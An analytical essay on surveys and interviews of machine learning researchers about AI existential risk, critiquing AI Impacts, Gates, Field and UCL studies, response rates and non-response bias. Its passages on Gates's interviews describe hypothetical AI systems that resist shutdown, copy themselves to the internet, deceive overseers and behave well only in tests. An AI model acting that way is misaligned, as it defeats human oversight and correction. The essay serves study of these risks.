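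The scales are probably part of the explanation. Respondents can call a problem very important and think the same of ten others. Only the highest answer on importance involves comparing the problem with the rest of the field, and the 21% who chose it are not far from the 27% who thought the work more valuable.

A problem's difficulty can also reduce the value of working on it. Suppose solving alignment would be worth ten times as much as making image recognition robust, but a year's work has a 1% chance of solving alignment and a 20% chance of achieving robustness. The expected value of the year is 10 × 0.01, or 0.1, for alignment and 1 × 0.20, or 0.2, for robustness. A researcher who believes these numbers should call alignment more important and harder, but less valuable to work on.

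The question was also about the value of working on the problem *today*, and respondents to the same survey in aggregate gave a 50% chance of HLMI within about 37 years. Some of Gates's interviewees thought it hard to predict how future systems would fail until those systems were closer. Gates had some sympathy with this, since people who worried about AI in the 1950s knew nothing of deep learning and could hardly have made much progress on alignment. Gates would also wait if AGI were several big discoveries and 300 years away, but thought it might come in 10, 20 or 40 years, which would make waiting risky.

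The importance question may simply have been easy to say yes to. Three of its five answers meant yes, so people answering at random would have said yes 60% of the time, compared with the actual 82%. The passage also carried the name of a well-known AI scientist. None of this would account for the 58% in the top two categories, but the 27% is a better guide to how many researchers would have wanted the field to shift its efforts towards Russell's problem.

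### The intelligence explosion

AI Impacts included another argument in its 2016 and 2022 surveys. It says that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, and that this feedback loop could make progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. The argument matters for existential risk because people would have much less time to notice and correct a badly written objective.

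| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 25% | 20% |
| 21–40% | 24% | 26% |
| 41–60% | 22% | 21% |
| 61–80% | 17% | 26% |
| 81–100% | 12% | 7% |

In AI Impacts' summary, 54% of respondents gave the argument at least an about-even chance of being correct in 2022, up from 51% in 2016. The 2022 answers could equally be summarised as 46% thinking it unlikely and 33% thinking it likely. The average probability, calculated from the midpoint of each range, was about 45% in 2022 and 43% in 2016. Researchers were divided in both years, although fewer chose the two extreme answers in 2022.

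Other answers suggest that the typical respondent expected an acceleration, but a slower one. The median estimate was a 20% chance that technological improvement would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years after HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty years. Both figures were the same as in 2016. The median chance of machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" was 10% within two years, also unchanged, and 60% within thirty years, up from 50%.

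Respondents were more receptive to the argument than one would expect from the 20%, perhaps because the argument is only that the feedback loop *could* have this effect, and within five years instead of two. These answers barely changed in six years, so a growing belief in an intelligence explosion is unlikely to explain the rise in support for safety research over the same period.

### The interviews

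Gates's conversations with researchers give people's reasons, which the multiple-choice answers lack. The invitation to the NeurIPS and ICML researchers described a study of how active researchers saw AI and the future of the field. It mentioned the benefits and risks of AI in general, but left out AI safety and the risks from advanced AI to avoid attracting people with strong views about them.

Gates roughly recalled that fewer than 5% of the conference researchers accepted the invitation. Gates thought those who accepted were more likely to be friendly, sociable people who had time to spare, liked talking about their work or wanted the payment. The 97 interviewees had a median age of about 30, and 87 were men. PhD students were the largest group, at 38. Because the invitation was vague, those who accepted were probably about as worried about extinction as those who did not. But friendly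 people may find it harder to tell an interviewer that an argument is nonsense.

The interviews began with general questions about the benefits and risks of AI. Gates then described the progress of the previous ten years and asked whether AGI would ever exist, and when. At some point in the conversation, 75% of interviewees said that it would, while 22% thought that it never would. For the alignment question, Gates then asked what they thought of the argument that very intelligent systems will not pursue "exactly what their designers intended", and that this is dangerous. The last of the three core questions, on instrumental incentives, was about the argument that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to stop anyone from shutting them off or limiting their pursuit of their goals, and that this too is dangerous.

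Of the 95 people who responded to the alignment argument, 55 (58%) called it valid at some point. However, 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 did both within an hour. If only those who never called it invalid counted as agreeing, the share would be 37 out of 95, or 39%. It is fairer to say that between two fifths and three fifths agreed than to give either figure alone.

Some of this wavering may come from the question, which contains two claims. The first is hard to deny, because nearly every complicated machine fails to do exactly what its designers intended. The claim that this failure is dangerous is much more open to dispute. An interviewee who accepted the first claim and rejected the second could easily have seemed to agree at one moment and disagree at the next. One person, who was not the interviewer, then sorted most of the responses into categories, and nobody systematically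 checked them all.

Interviewees were also split on instrumental incentives, and Gates found them "much less agreeable" about this argument than about alignment. Gates attributed the difference partly to the argument's implication that things might become very dangerous. Some interviews didn't reach this question because earlier questions took up the time.

Agreement with the alignment argument seemed to vary between branches of AI. Researchers in computer vision and NLP were less likely to accept it, and those working on near-term safety, including privacy and fairness, were very likely to. But these comparisons are sensitive to how researchers are classified. Fewer than half of those who described their own work as deep learning called the argument valid, compared with 65% of those classified as deep learning researchers from their websites and Google Scholar profiles.

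People who had already heard of AI alignment were only slightly more likely to call the alignment argument valid. Roughly six in ten of them did, compared with a little over half of those who hadn't heard of it, and with so few people that gap could easily be chance. Of the 55 people who called the argument valid, 30 had not heard of AI alignment before.

Interviewees' views of the arguments were more strongly related to whether they expected AGI at all. People who found either argument valid were quite likely to believe that AGI would happen. The reverse held less strongly, so believing in AGI looks more like a precondition for worry than a cause of it. Views on AGI were not always firm, since nine of the 30 people who said at some point that it would not happen also estimated when it might.

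### The objections and Gates's replies

One of the most common objections to the alignment argument was that developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work. Gates replied that developers might well get better at alignment but wouldn't necessarily solve it completely, given who was building the systems and why. The objection has some force, because a company can't sell a product that ignores its customers' wishes. It is more convincing for faults that show up early and do little harm than for those that appear only once a system is powerful.

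Some interviewees expected testing to catch the faults before release. Gates answers in the talk that developers may get only one attempt if a badly aligned system has an instrumental incentive to avoid being switched off. The two arguments are therefore more closely connected than the separate questions suggest. Researchers who reject instrumental incentives can reasonably rely on testing, but if those incentives exist, a system might behave well in tests and differently afterwards.

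Others pointed out that humans have alignment problems too, and society survives them. Gates offered three differences between humans and AI. Most people have far less power than a very general AI would. People also share a biology and much of their culture, while an AI's values could be much more alien. And humans design AI systems, so they have a chance to get the values right that they don't have with one another. Only the first two differences are reasons to expect more danger from AI; the third is a reason to do alignment research, and an optimist could use it too.

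Another group thought that alignment didn't need to be perfect. This was an easy reply to give because Gates's question included the word "exactly". In Russell's terms, a variable missing from the objective does harm only if people care about it, and an assistant that books a slightly worse hotel than its owner wanted threatens no one. The real disagreement is about whether small errors stay small when a system becomes very capable, which the interviews couldn't resolve.

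The most common objection to the argument about instrumental incentives was that nobody would design an AI's objective in a way that produced them or made them a problem. The next most common was that humans or other AI systems would monitor the AI. Gates considered some form of human oversight essential but not sufficient, because a system that reasons better than its overseer could deceive them. Some said people could always physically stop the machine. Gates replied that a system with human-level intelligence might foresee this and copy itself to the internet. Some suggested not telling the AI that anyone could shut it down. Gates thought any system able to operate in the real world would discover this, just as it would discover that people die.

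These replies all assume a system that plans well and understands its own situation. Gates conceded in 2022 that existing systems did nothing of the kind, and said this was because they were not yet good enough at reasoning. A sceptic would say it was because the incentives don't exist. Under either explanation, the systems of 2022 would cause no such trouble, so researchers could not tell from those systems which was right.

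Some researchers who were unconvinced by the alignment arguments still worried about AI. In 17 interviews, people said they were more concerned about misuse than about misaligned AGI. Eleven interviewees thought AGI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks. Russia invaded Ukraine while Gates was still interviewing, and some researchers brought up the invasion and the danger of nuclear war.

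### What the interviews changed

Gates contacted the interviewees again five or six months later. Of the participants, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. About 95% responded, so these figures don't reflect only the most enthusiastic interviewees.

Interviewees who reported a lasting effect had not necessarily become more worried, since someone who came away with a better reason for dismissing the risk could also truthfully report one. Gates also had no comparison group of researchers who had talked for an hour about something else. In the months between interview and follow-up, AI companies announced several striking systems, including the image generator DALL-E 2 and DeepMind's Gato, which could play Atari games, hold a conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm. Interviewees would have found it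 hard to separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of this news.

Gates wasn't a neutral interviewer and didn't claim to be. The interviews were also debates, in which Gates often pushed back on objections. In the talk, Gates said there was "a very good possibility that we'll die early from AGI". Interviewees who sensed this view may have softened their disagreement, both in the interview and in the follow-up. But many still disagreed, so the effect of politeness can't have been overwhelming.

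The response at the Stanford talk suggests that the setting can affect how people judge the arguments. Gates spent 23 minutes explaining the case for existential risk, then invited the audience to type their opinions of the same arguments into the chat. Nearly all of them agreed, and Gates remarked that they were more agreeable than the researchers. They had chosen to attend, had just heard one side at length, and could see one another's answers.

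When asked whether they had changed their minds about anything during the interview, 24 of 58 people (41%) said yes. Thirteen of 55 (24%) were potentially interested in working on alignment, though almost all of them wanted to learn more first, or to have a specific research question or an incentive. Gates tended not to ask either question when people seemed unconvinced, so as not to annoy them. If everyone without a response is counted as a no, the figures fall to 25% and 13% of all 97 interviewees. The true figures lie somewhere between these and the percentages among people who responded.

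Many who weren't interested in alignment research gave practical reasons. They had other skills and priorities, or felt too far from the forefront. Some wanted to see examples of the problem in current systems first. These reasons help explain AI Impacts' finding that more people thought the problem important than thought it especially valuable to work on.

### Which readings researchers liked

If an hour with a persuasive interviewer could affect researchers' beliefs, the presentation of the arguments might matter as much as their content. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022) tested this on a small scale. About 28 researchers, randomly selected from those with papers at three large machine learning conferences in 2021 (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), rated each of eight short introductions to the arguments from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it,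 how far they agreed with it and how informative it was.

*More Is Different for AI*, a series of posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, came first overall. Gates's own talk came second and Sam Bowman's appeal to NLP researchers third. John Schulman's answers to common questions about alignment came fourth, an essay by Russell fifth, and Paul Christiano's talk on alignment research sixth. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard came seventh, and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on power-seeking AI came last. In their comments, participants often asked to hear from AI researchers and to see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

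Gates and Burns conclude that researchers prefer technical material by their own colleagues, and note that people who already worry about AI admire several of the items near the bottom of the ranking. The ranking fits this conclusion, but researchers may also have liked Steinhardt's posts because they contain less to object to. In the discussion below *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, readers pointed out that the posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk. Another reader suggested that the problem was the content of the materials and not their presentation.

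Gates's talk came second even though much of it is about alignment and existential risk, which is evidence against the simplest form of this criticism. However, participants had been emailing with Gates and were waiting for Gates to pay them, so they may have been reluctant to criticise the talk. Gates answered that participants seemed quite happy to criticise, and that their comments on the talk looked much like those on the other items.

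The design makes it hard to conclude more. Everyone went through the items in the same order and saw who had written them, so a preference for a famous name would look the same as a preference for a good argument. The top two items had average liking scores of 5.7 and 5.4, and a reader calculated that a gap this size would arise by chance about 29% of the time if participants liked both equally. Most importantly, nobody asked participants whether an item had changed their minds. The test measured what researchers enjoyed and agreed with, and a text can score well on both if it matches what they already think.

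### Whether unfamiliarity explains low concern

People who worry about AI often suspect that their critics haven't read the arguments. To find out whether this is true, Severin Field surveyed 111 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Most of the 1,090 people he emailed were NeurIPS authors, and about 10% responded. The respondents also included PhD students, engineers and safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme in Cambridge that Field attended.

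Respondents rated their knowledge of four ideas from the safety literature. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or knew it only by name, compared with 63% for instrumental convergence (the literature's name for the idea behind instrumental incentives) and 58% for scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors). The abstract mistakenly says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. In fact, 21% knew it well or knew a fair amount about it, and 37% knew at least a little.

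Among the academics, 70% knew at least a little about the alignment problem. In Gates's interviews, 41% had heard of AI alignment. The samples are too different to compare exactly, but the term very likely spread in the years when ChatGPT made AI a public issue.

Respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements, which Field based on objections raised in 42 of Gates's interviews. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. About half (51%) thought that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation, although most were barely familiar with the technical name for this idea.

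Field identifies two outlooks. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think we can always turn it off and that the risks are overstated, while people who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect it to resist being turned off. The first group knew less about safety concepts, so Field infers that some scepticism "may stem more from unfamiliarity with research than disagreement with its premises".

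The correlations are too weak to give that conclusion much support. On a scale from −1 to 1, familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that the risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinions. Its correlation with the view that we can always turn AI off was −0.30, the strongest of the fifteen that Field reports between concepts and key beliefs. For the alignment problem, the best-known concept, no correlation was larger than 0.12 in either direction. Familiarity with any of the concepts had almost no correlation with agreement that researchers should be concerned.

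Field's figure marks most of the fifteen correlations as statistically significant, including some of 0.12 or less. This can't be right, since the appendix gives a p-value of 0.22 for a correlation of 0.14. Judging by the other p-values there, about 83 people answered both kinds of question, and only four of the fifteen correlations are significant at the usual 5% level. None would remain significant after Holm's correction for multiple comparisons.

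Safety researchers, who made up about 9% of the sample, probably account for some of the pattern. They knew the concepts from their jobs, and they were very worried. For example, 15% of people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. If the first group had 20 members, three would have agreed. If seven of the 17 who didn't agree were safety researchers, removing them would leave three out of 13 agreeing, or 23%. The gap would fall from 26 points to 18, with only 13 people left in the first group.

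Even a strong correlation would not show that learning about alignment makes people worry. People who already find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it, and some make a career of studying it. A background in philosophy, or friends who work on AI safety, could lead to both knowledge and worry. Familiarity with technical machine learning was associated with less worry. Respondents who knew more about Markov random fields, an advanced statistical tool, were more likely to think AGI too far away to worry about, with a correlation of 0.28. This correlation does not show that studying Markov random fields makes people complacent, either.

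Field ran an experiment in the same survey that can distinguish between these explanations. He assigned each respondent at random to one of four short readings and compared their opinions before and after. One was by Russell, on alignment. Another, from an essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, gave a vivid scenario of the near future. The third was Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies, and the fourth was a *Wired* article about AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Respondents found Russell's text the most convincing, but none of the readings had a significant effect on their beliefs.

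That is the only direct test of the claim that exposure to the arguments raises concern, and it doesn't support the claim, but the test is weak. Only 87 people got past the reading, so each text had about 22 readers. Opinions varied so much that the final answers of two such groups would have to differ by about 0.7 points on the five-point scale to be statistically significant, and a passage that takes less than five minutes to read is unlikely to move anyone that far. Gates's interviews lasted up to an hour and let people raise objections and hear replies, which may be why half of the interviewees reported an effect. Testing this would require randomly assigning researchers to such a conversation or to one on another subject, then having someone with no stake in the result ask for their opinions months later.

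## Who answered and who did not

AI researchers have no equivalent of the medical register, which a survey of doctors can use to draw its sample. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that they found no ready-made sampling frame, the list of people from which a survey draws its sample. Anyone who wants to survey the field has to use a list compiled for another purpose.

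The surveys of 2016, 2019 and 2022 all drew their samples from the author lists of NeurIPS and ICML. Zhang and colleagues defend the choice because these were the two largest conferences, covered the field in general and published widely cited work. Any other list would also have spoiled the comparison with 2016, so later surveys tended to keep the same conferences.

### Whom the lists leave out

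Zhang and colleagues warn that their sample may underrepresent industry researchers who concentrate on products. They say it may also lean towards machine learning over other approaches to AI, and towards theory over applications. It leaves out, for example, roboticists who publish only at robotics conferences and programmers who write planning software from hand-made logical rules.

About 35% of the 2019 respondents worked in industry, some of them while also holding a university post. The people missing are those whose employers keep their work secret or see no point in publishing it.

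In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objects that AI Impacts ignores the main conferences on AI and ethics. She was talking about the 2023 survey, which covered six venues, but her objection applies even more to the 2022 survey, which covered two. It is unclear how ethics researchers would have changed the results. They might see extinction as a distraction from present harms, but in Gates's interviews, people working on near-term safety, including privacy and fairness, were very likely to accept the alignment argument.

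A survey that recruits from an author list also sends one invitation to each person, whether a student with one paper or a professor with twenty. A third of the 2019 respondents were still working on a PhD.

In 2022 AI Impacts randomly divided all the authors from the 2021 conferences between its own survey and another team's. It then emailed everyone in its half whose address it could find, about 4,271 people. The random division does not bias the sample, but authors whose addresses AI Impacts could not find had no chance to answer.

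The choice of conferences probably matters little for researchers who publish, because respondents from the four venues added in 2023 had similar opinions to those from the original two. None of these surveys shows whether people who don't publish have similar opinions too.

### Two response rates for one survey

AI Impacts received 738 responses from those 4,271 people, or 17%. Zhang and colleagues published two response rates for the 2019 survey. In 2021 they reported 524 responses from 3,030 people, or 17%, and in 2022 they reported 524 from 2,652, or 20%.

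The denominators differ because the 2021 paper counts the people recontacted from 2016 as part of the sample. The 2022 paper treats them as a separate group, with a response rate of its own: 84 of 352, or 24%. (Adding 352 to 2,652 gives 3,004, which is still 26 short of 3,030. People who were on both lists would make the total smaller, so they can't explain the gap.)

The numerator should have changed too. If the 524 include the 84 from 2016, only 440 of the 2,652 newly contacted authors responded, a rate of 17%. If the 524 don't include them, 608 of about 3,004 people responded, an overall rate of 20%. One of the two papers seems to have divided by the wrong number, though a difference of three points hardly affects how much to trust the answers.

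Of the 524 respondents, 214 never answered the forecasting questions. Because of a technical error, part of the sample had received a questionnaire with some questions missing, and the team sent a corrected one in March 2020. Some of the 214 may have received the faulty form and ignored the second request. Another 12 respondents gave impossible forecasts, such as a 40% chance that a technology will exist within ten years and a 30% chance that it will exist within twenty, and two typed text that nobody could interpret. That left forecasts from 296 people, or 11% of the authors contacted.

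In 2019, 373 people answered the question about good and bad outcomes, about 12% of everyone invited. In 2022, 559 people answered it, or 13%. The medians of 2% and 5% for an extremely bad outcome therefore come from roughly one in eight of those invited.

### Why a response rate does not measure bias

These response rates are ordinary. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace cites an analysis by Hamilton (2003) of 199 surveys, which had a median response rate of 26%. Surveys sent to more people had lower response rates, with about 10% expected for more than 20,000 invitations, and specialists such as scientists also tended to respond less.

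A survey with an ordinary response rate can still give a badly biased result if people's views on the question affect whether they answer. Non-response doesn't bias the result if the people who answer hold the same views as those who don't.

Suppose a field has 1,900 researchers, and those who see at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome are twice as likely as the rest to answer a survey.

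| Chance given to an extremely bad outcome | Researchers | Response rate | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10% | 600 | 20% | 120 |
| Less than 10% | 1,300 | 10% | 130 |
| Total | 1,900 | 13% | 250 |

In the survey, 120 of 250 respondents, or 48%, would put the probability at 10% or more, the same share AI Impacts found in 2022. But in the whole field, the share would be 600 of 1,900, or 32%.

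If the organisers sent more reminders and doubled both response rates, to 40% and 20%, they would get 240 worried answers out of 500, which is again 48%. The overall response rate would rise from 13% to 26%, but the error would stay the same because it depends only on the ratio of the two groups' response rates.

If *q* is the reported share and the worried group is *r* times as likely to answer as everyone else, the true share is

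*q* / (*q* + *r*(1 − *q*))

With *q* = 0.48 and *r* = 2, this gives 0.48 / 1.52, or about 32%. If worried researchers were instead half as likely to answer, perhaps because they were tired of the subject, the true share would be 65%.

An *r* of 1.5 gives 38%, the share that AI Impacts found in 2023. So if worried researchers were one and a half times as likely as others to answer in 2022, and no more likely in 2023, that difference could explain the whole fall from 48% to 38%. A similar difference could explain why the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50% chance rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. If these people were no more likely than others to answer in 2016 but three times as likely in 2022, the formula reduces the 9% to 3%.

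The median is harder to shift. A quarter of the 2022 respondents put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at zero. For half the field to hold that view, those who held it would have to have been only a third as likely to answer as everyone else. In the example with *r* = 2, the median would be 5% or somewhat lower, but still above zero.

### What is known about the people who did not answer

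The organisers could not know the opinions of people who did not answer, so they relied on indirect checks. AI Impacts did not make most of these checks until 2023.

| Check | 2019 survey | 2022 AI Impacts survey | 2023 AI Impacts survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds of respondents and non-respondents | Compared | No published comparison | Compared |
| Effect of logos and affiliations on response | No published trial | Informal trial | No published trial |
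| Answers of people who had thought little about the subject | No published analysis | No published analysis | Median of 5% |
| Authors from other venues | Not invited | Not invited | Similar opinions |

In 2019 Zhang and colleagues looked up public information on all the respondents and on 446 non-respondents chosen at random. Respondents had an average h-index of 14.4, compared with 19.7 for non-respondents. (A researcher's h-index is the largest number n for which she has n papers with at least n citations each.) Of the respondents, 80% worked in universities, compared with 68% of non-respondents. Men made up 91% of respondents and 89% of non-respondents. The team saw no sign of "concerning levels of response bias".

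This fits Margaret Mitchell's guess in Scientific American about who replies to such invitations. She ignored the one she received in 2023 because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She expects the people who do answer to be more junior, or keen to make their voices heard.

Overrepresenting one group distorts the results only if its opinions differ from those of the others, and then usually not by much. Given the 17% response rate, about 70% of everyone invited in 2019 must have worked in universities, so academics were overrepresented among respondents by ten percentage points. If academics were ten points more likely than others to give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, their overrepresentation would raise the overall share giving that answer by one point. In 2023, seniority made little difference to the answers.

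This check is limited because two professors with the same h-index at the same university can disagree completely about AI. However, 84 people had also answered the 2016 survey, which allows a small comparison of their opinions at the time with those of all 2016 respondents. On the scale from −2 to +2 for the long-run effect of HLMI, the 68 people who answered that question in both years had averaged 0.48 in 2016, compared with 0.52 for everyone. The 49 people with usable forecasts from both years had, in aggregate, given HLMI a 50% chance by 2062, compared with 2058 for all 2016 respondents.

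The people who answered again had originally held much the same views as the whole group. Only 24% answered again, which also suggests that having 15 minutes free mattered more than having strong feelings about AI. But the groups were small, and everyone in them had already agreed to answer once, so people who never answer surveys could be different.

### Logos, money and a vague invitation

Grace ran the only trial on the 2022 sample, sending invitations under various combinations of names and logos. These included AI Impacts, Oxford University, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (which studied threats to human survival) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for its warnings about extinction from AI. Some invitations had none of these. In AI Impacts' FAQ, she reports that the logos she tried all produced response rates of 8 or 9% before the reminders went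 out. Among the affiliations, Oxford by itself did especially well and Oxford with the Future of Humanity Institute did especially badly, which she attributes to chance.

She calls this "not a careful scientific experiment", since her aim was to get more answers and she changed other parts of the invitation during the trial. A more basic problem is that the trial measured how many people responded, but bias depends on which people responded. If MIRI's logo attracted 50 worried researchers and put off 50 sceptics, the response rate would stay the same but the answers would change a great deal.

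Payment addresses the problem more directly, because it gives people a reason to answer that is unrelated to their interest in the subject. Zhang's team held a lottery that offered one in ten respondents a $250 gift card, and AI Impacts paid each respondent $50 in 2023. A researcher bored by talk of extinction may still spend 15 minutes on a survey for $50, although the money probably appeals more to a student than to a senior scientist at a technology company.

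AI Impacts also keeps its invitations vague. The one from 2023 describes the topic as "the future of AI progress" and doesn't mention risk. The 2022 invitation linked to the 2016 survey's Google Scholar page, which doesn't mention extinction. The 2023 invitation also linked to the report on the 2022 survey. The second point of that report's summary gives the 5% chance of an outcome like human extinction, so a curious recipient could have found it within a minute or two, although Grace says the report doesn't get to the subject for a while.

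Others could learn that the survey asked about extinction by opening the questionnaire. Grace says that about 15% of those who looked at questions left without answering any. They could see only the first three pages, and extinction comes up on the third. If the 2,778 respondents in 2023 were the other 85%, about 490 people left this way. If all of them had left because they objected to the topic, and would have given an extremely bad outcome no chance, their answers would have lowered the share at or above 5% from 58% to 49% and the median to just below 5%. Many of them probably left before the third page or for unrelated reasons, so the real effect must be much smaller.

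Even a vague invitation can draw more responses from people with certain opinions. Someone who thinks AI will soon be very powerful has more reason to answer a survey about its future than someone who expects modest improvements. In Gates's interviews, people who expected AGI were also more inclined to accept the arguments for concern.

### People who had hardly thought about it

The best evidence on whether worry about extinction affected who responded comes from 2023, when AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "very little" or "a little" had at most discussed the subject a few times. They are unlikely to have taken the survey out of fear of extinction, and few would have recognised the organisers. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as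 for the whole sample.

Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given the subject "a great deal" of thought. Grace uses this as a rough upper limit on the share who work on AI safety, since people who do would surely say the subject particularly interested them. She thinks such people are probably more likely to take part, and a few wrote to check that their colleagues had received an invitation. But if everyone in that 10.3% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance and they were all removed, 53% of the remaining respondents would still have given it at least 5%, so the median would not change.

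These results make it very unlikely that the 5% figure came from having too many respondents who were already very worried about AI. They are less informative about sceptics who didn't respond, because excluding the worried respondents doesn't supply the sceptics' missing answers. Relying on the respondents least likely to have selected themselves also has a drawback, because their estimates rest on the least thought.

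Some of the bias that AI Impacts measured in 2023 lowered the estimates of risk. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invited researcher, and those who responded had higher median estimates for extinction or disempowerment. Women responded at 66% of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited.

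The 2022 survey asked nearly the same questions as the 2023 survey, and the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both, so it is reasonable to extend the reassurance about that median to 2022. The reassurance doesn't extend to the 2022 mean of 14% or to the 48% of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance, since both figures were lower in 2023.

### The case against the organisers

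Critics also ask who runs and funds these surveys. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both support effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and counts AI among the main threats to humanity. According to AI Impacts, the FTX Future Fund, another funder close to the movement, encouraged the 2022 survey and would have paid for it if the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had not gone bankrupt. The acknowledgements include Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, who have both written at length about the danger from advanced AI.

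Critics can argue, without claiming that anyone cheated, that the people who write surveys about extinction will be those who think it is the central question about AI, not those who think it a distraction. Newspapers then report a growing set of numbers about extinction, while nobody produces comparable numbers about surveillance or discrimination. O'Donovan and colleagues say that the 2023 survey treated its respondents as if they had privileged access to the future and gave them no way to frame the risks differently.

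The questions may deter sceptics from responding. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questionnaire and declined to fill it in. He told Scientific American that many of the questions were written from the "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some, respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer to these could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without describing how it would happen.

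A survey of opinion on existential risk needs answers from people like Dietterich, but his are missing. In 2022, 83% of the people invited gave no answers. A critic can fairly say that the organisers don't know how many of these people are like Dietterich, and that most of the evidence to the contrary comes from the organisers themselves.

Grace replies in AI Impacts' FAQ that she has little reason to please funders. She says that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, and that much of what she raised for the survey went to respondents. She adds that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing non-response bias if doing so made her feel obliged to introduce bias. She told Scientific American that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think, and that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to extinction from AI.

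This is a good answer to the charge of deliberate distortion but a weaker one to the complaint about the agenda, since money may be easy to find because the funders already like the question. Her better argument about the agenda is that researchers' views on existential risk deserve at least one survey, whatever else people study. Many had assumed that nobody who worked in AI was worried, which would have been a good reason for the public to relax if it had been true.

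Open Philanthropy also funded the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, as did the Long-Term Future Fund and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. That survey found the lowest median of all, 2%. This is only one case, but it is some evidence against the idea that such funders reliably get alarming numbers.

Grace says she knows of a few sceptics who refused to take part. In 2024 AI Impacts added a link that let people say why they didn't want to take the survey. Only 12 did, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent what they expected such research to lead to, such as campaigns to slow AI down. From this she guesses that such objections might explain something like 10% of non-responses, though she thinks that unlikely.

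Even if 10% of the 3,533 people who didn't respond in 2022, about 353, would have given an extremely bad outcome no chance, the effect would be limited. If the other non-respondents were merely busy and thought like the respondents, the share of the whole group who gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance would fall only from 48% to 44%. The greater danger for the survey is that, among the thousands of people contacted, mild sceptics may have been slightly more likely to delete the email, which a comment box would not detect.

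Another criticism is that too few people answered. Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that only 81 people had put the risk from uncontrolled AI at 10% or higher in 2022. The article calls it a stretch to turn these 81 into half of all AI researchers, of whom there are hundreds of thousands. But the size of the field makes almost no difference to the margin of error. If 81 people in a truly random sample of 162 give a certain answer, the margin is about 8 points either way, whether the field has 5,000 members or 500,000. Generalizing to the whole field is a stretch because it treats the people who replied as a random sample.

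Techdirt also held it against the 2022 survey that no peer-reviewed journal had published it. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* had already published the nearly identical 2016 survey, and in October 2025 Grace and colleagues published the 2023 survey there too. The method can therefore pass peer review, though reviewers know no more than the organisers about the people who did not respond.

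### A survey that let researchers name their own worries

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) ran a survey with a different sampling frame, funder and kind of question. The first results appeared in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), under a British government programme on responsible AI.

The team collected 43,325 papers on AI, machine learning, computer vision and language from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. The papers dated from January 2020 to February 2024, and the team found 165,226 authors. It invited 99,516 of them, chosen at random, and sent two reminders but offered no payment. This list is far broader than that of two selective conferences, and includes scientists in other fields who apply AI and social scientists who study it. Of the respondents,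 23% worked in industry or the public sector.

O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6% for the UCL survey, while Grace gives 4%. The higher figure counts the 7,595 people who started the survey. Of these, 5,318 finished, and the team analysed 4,260, or 4.3% of the people invited, after dropping those who had not ticked the consent box. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 15% of those contacted entered at least one answer and 14% reached the last question, compared with 7.6% who started the UCL survey and 5.3% who finished it.

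Grace also complains that the team seems to have made no effort to measure non-response bias, and that it was not transparent about how it chose its population. She is right that a comparison with non-respondents is missing. The second complaint no longer holds, because the 2026 paper describes how the team found and selected authors to survey.

The best-known result comes from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories, placing each answer in up to three.

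| Greatest worry about AI | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Poor public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

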